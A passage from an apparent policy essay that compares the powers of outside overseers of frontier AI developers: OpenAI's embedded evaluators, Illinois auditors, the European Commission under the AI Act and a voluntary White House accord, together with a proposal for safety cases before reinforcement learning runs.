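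The evaluators can see a lot, including unreleased models, training data and behaviour that monitors have flagged. But Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four evaluators seem free to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

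An evaluator's publication terms matter as much as its access. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes Apollo's terms with OpenAI. OpenAI can request the removal of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, which is better than a report that hides the gap. The terms don't give Apollo the power to halt a training run.

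Illinois law requires audits, so companies can't decline them. But an auditor, like the inspector who reads the plant's dosing log every quarter, checks only after the event. The audit's value also depends on the standard the auditor applies. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that new legislation increasingly uses companies' own frameworks to hold them accountable. A company can then pass by faithfully following a weak framework. Anthropic already commissions an outside review of its own policy roughly once a year, and says the review covers procedure, not outcomes. An audit finding can embarrass a company or give a court something to act on, but it doesn't stop a model by itself.

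The European Commission has stronger powers over general-purpose models. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. This measure is crude, but a developer can forecast it before training starts. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for such models. It can demand documents and evaluate a model directly. It can also require a provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or withdraw it.

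The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers more American companies than OpenAI's programme. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it on 29 September. According to the Associated Press, the accord is voluntary and provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It has had some effect, since OpenAI cites it as one reason for its embedded evaluators.

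| Outside guardian | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators at OpenAI | Selected models, data, monitoring records and approved staff | Nothing directly |
| Auditors under Illinois law | The records and procedures that the audit covers | Nothing by the audit alone |
| European Commission | Documents, and the model itself in an evaluation | A model's availability in the EU |
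| White House accord | What the company's outside auditor examines | Nothing, if a company refuses |

The Commission is the most powerful outside guardian, but its clearest power to stop a model applies to the market, a later stage than training and testing. The July attack, Anthropic's breaches and the September incident all happened while companies were training or testing models, and only the companies could halt that work at once.

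OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, proposes a check at the earlier stage. A developer would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, ideally a full evidence-based argument like those used in aviation. If the developer's own leaders approved the document, they would have better evidence but the same conflict of interest. An outside body with the power of approval could refuse before the danger existed, as Green wants for government algorithms. It would need experts who understood the evidence and didn't depend on the company for work, and a run costing $100 million might have to wait while they read it.
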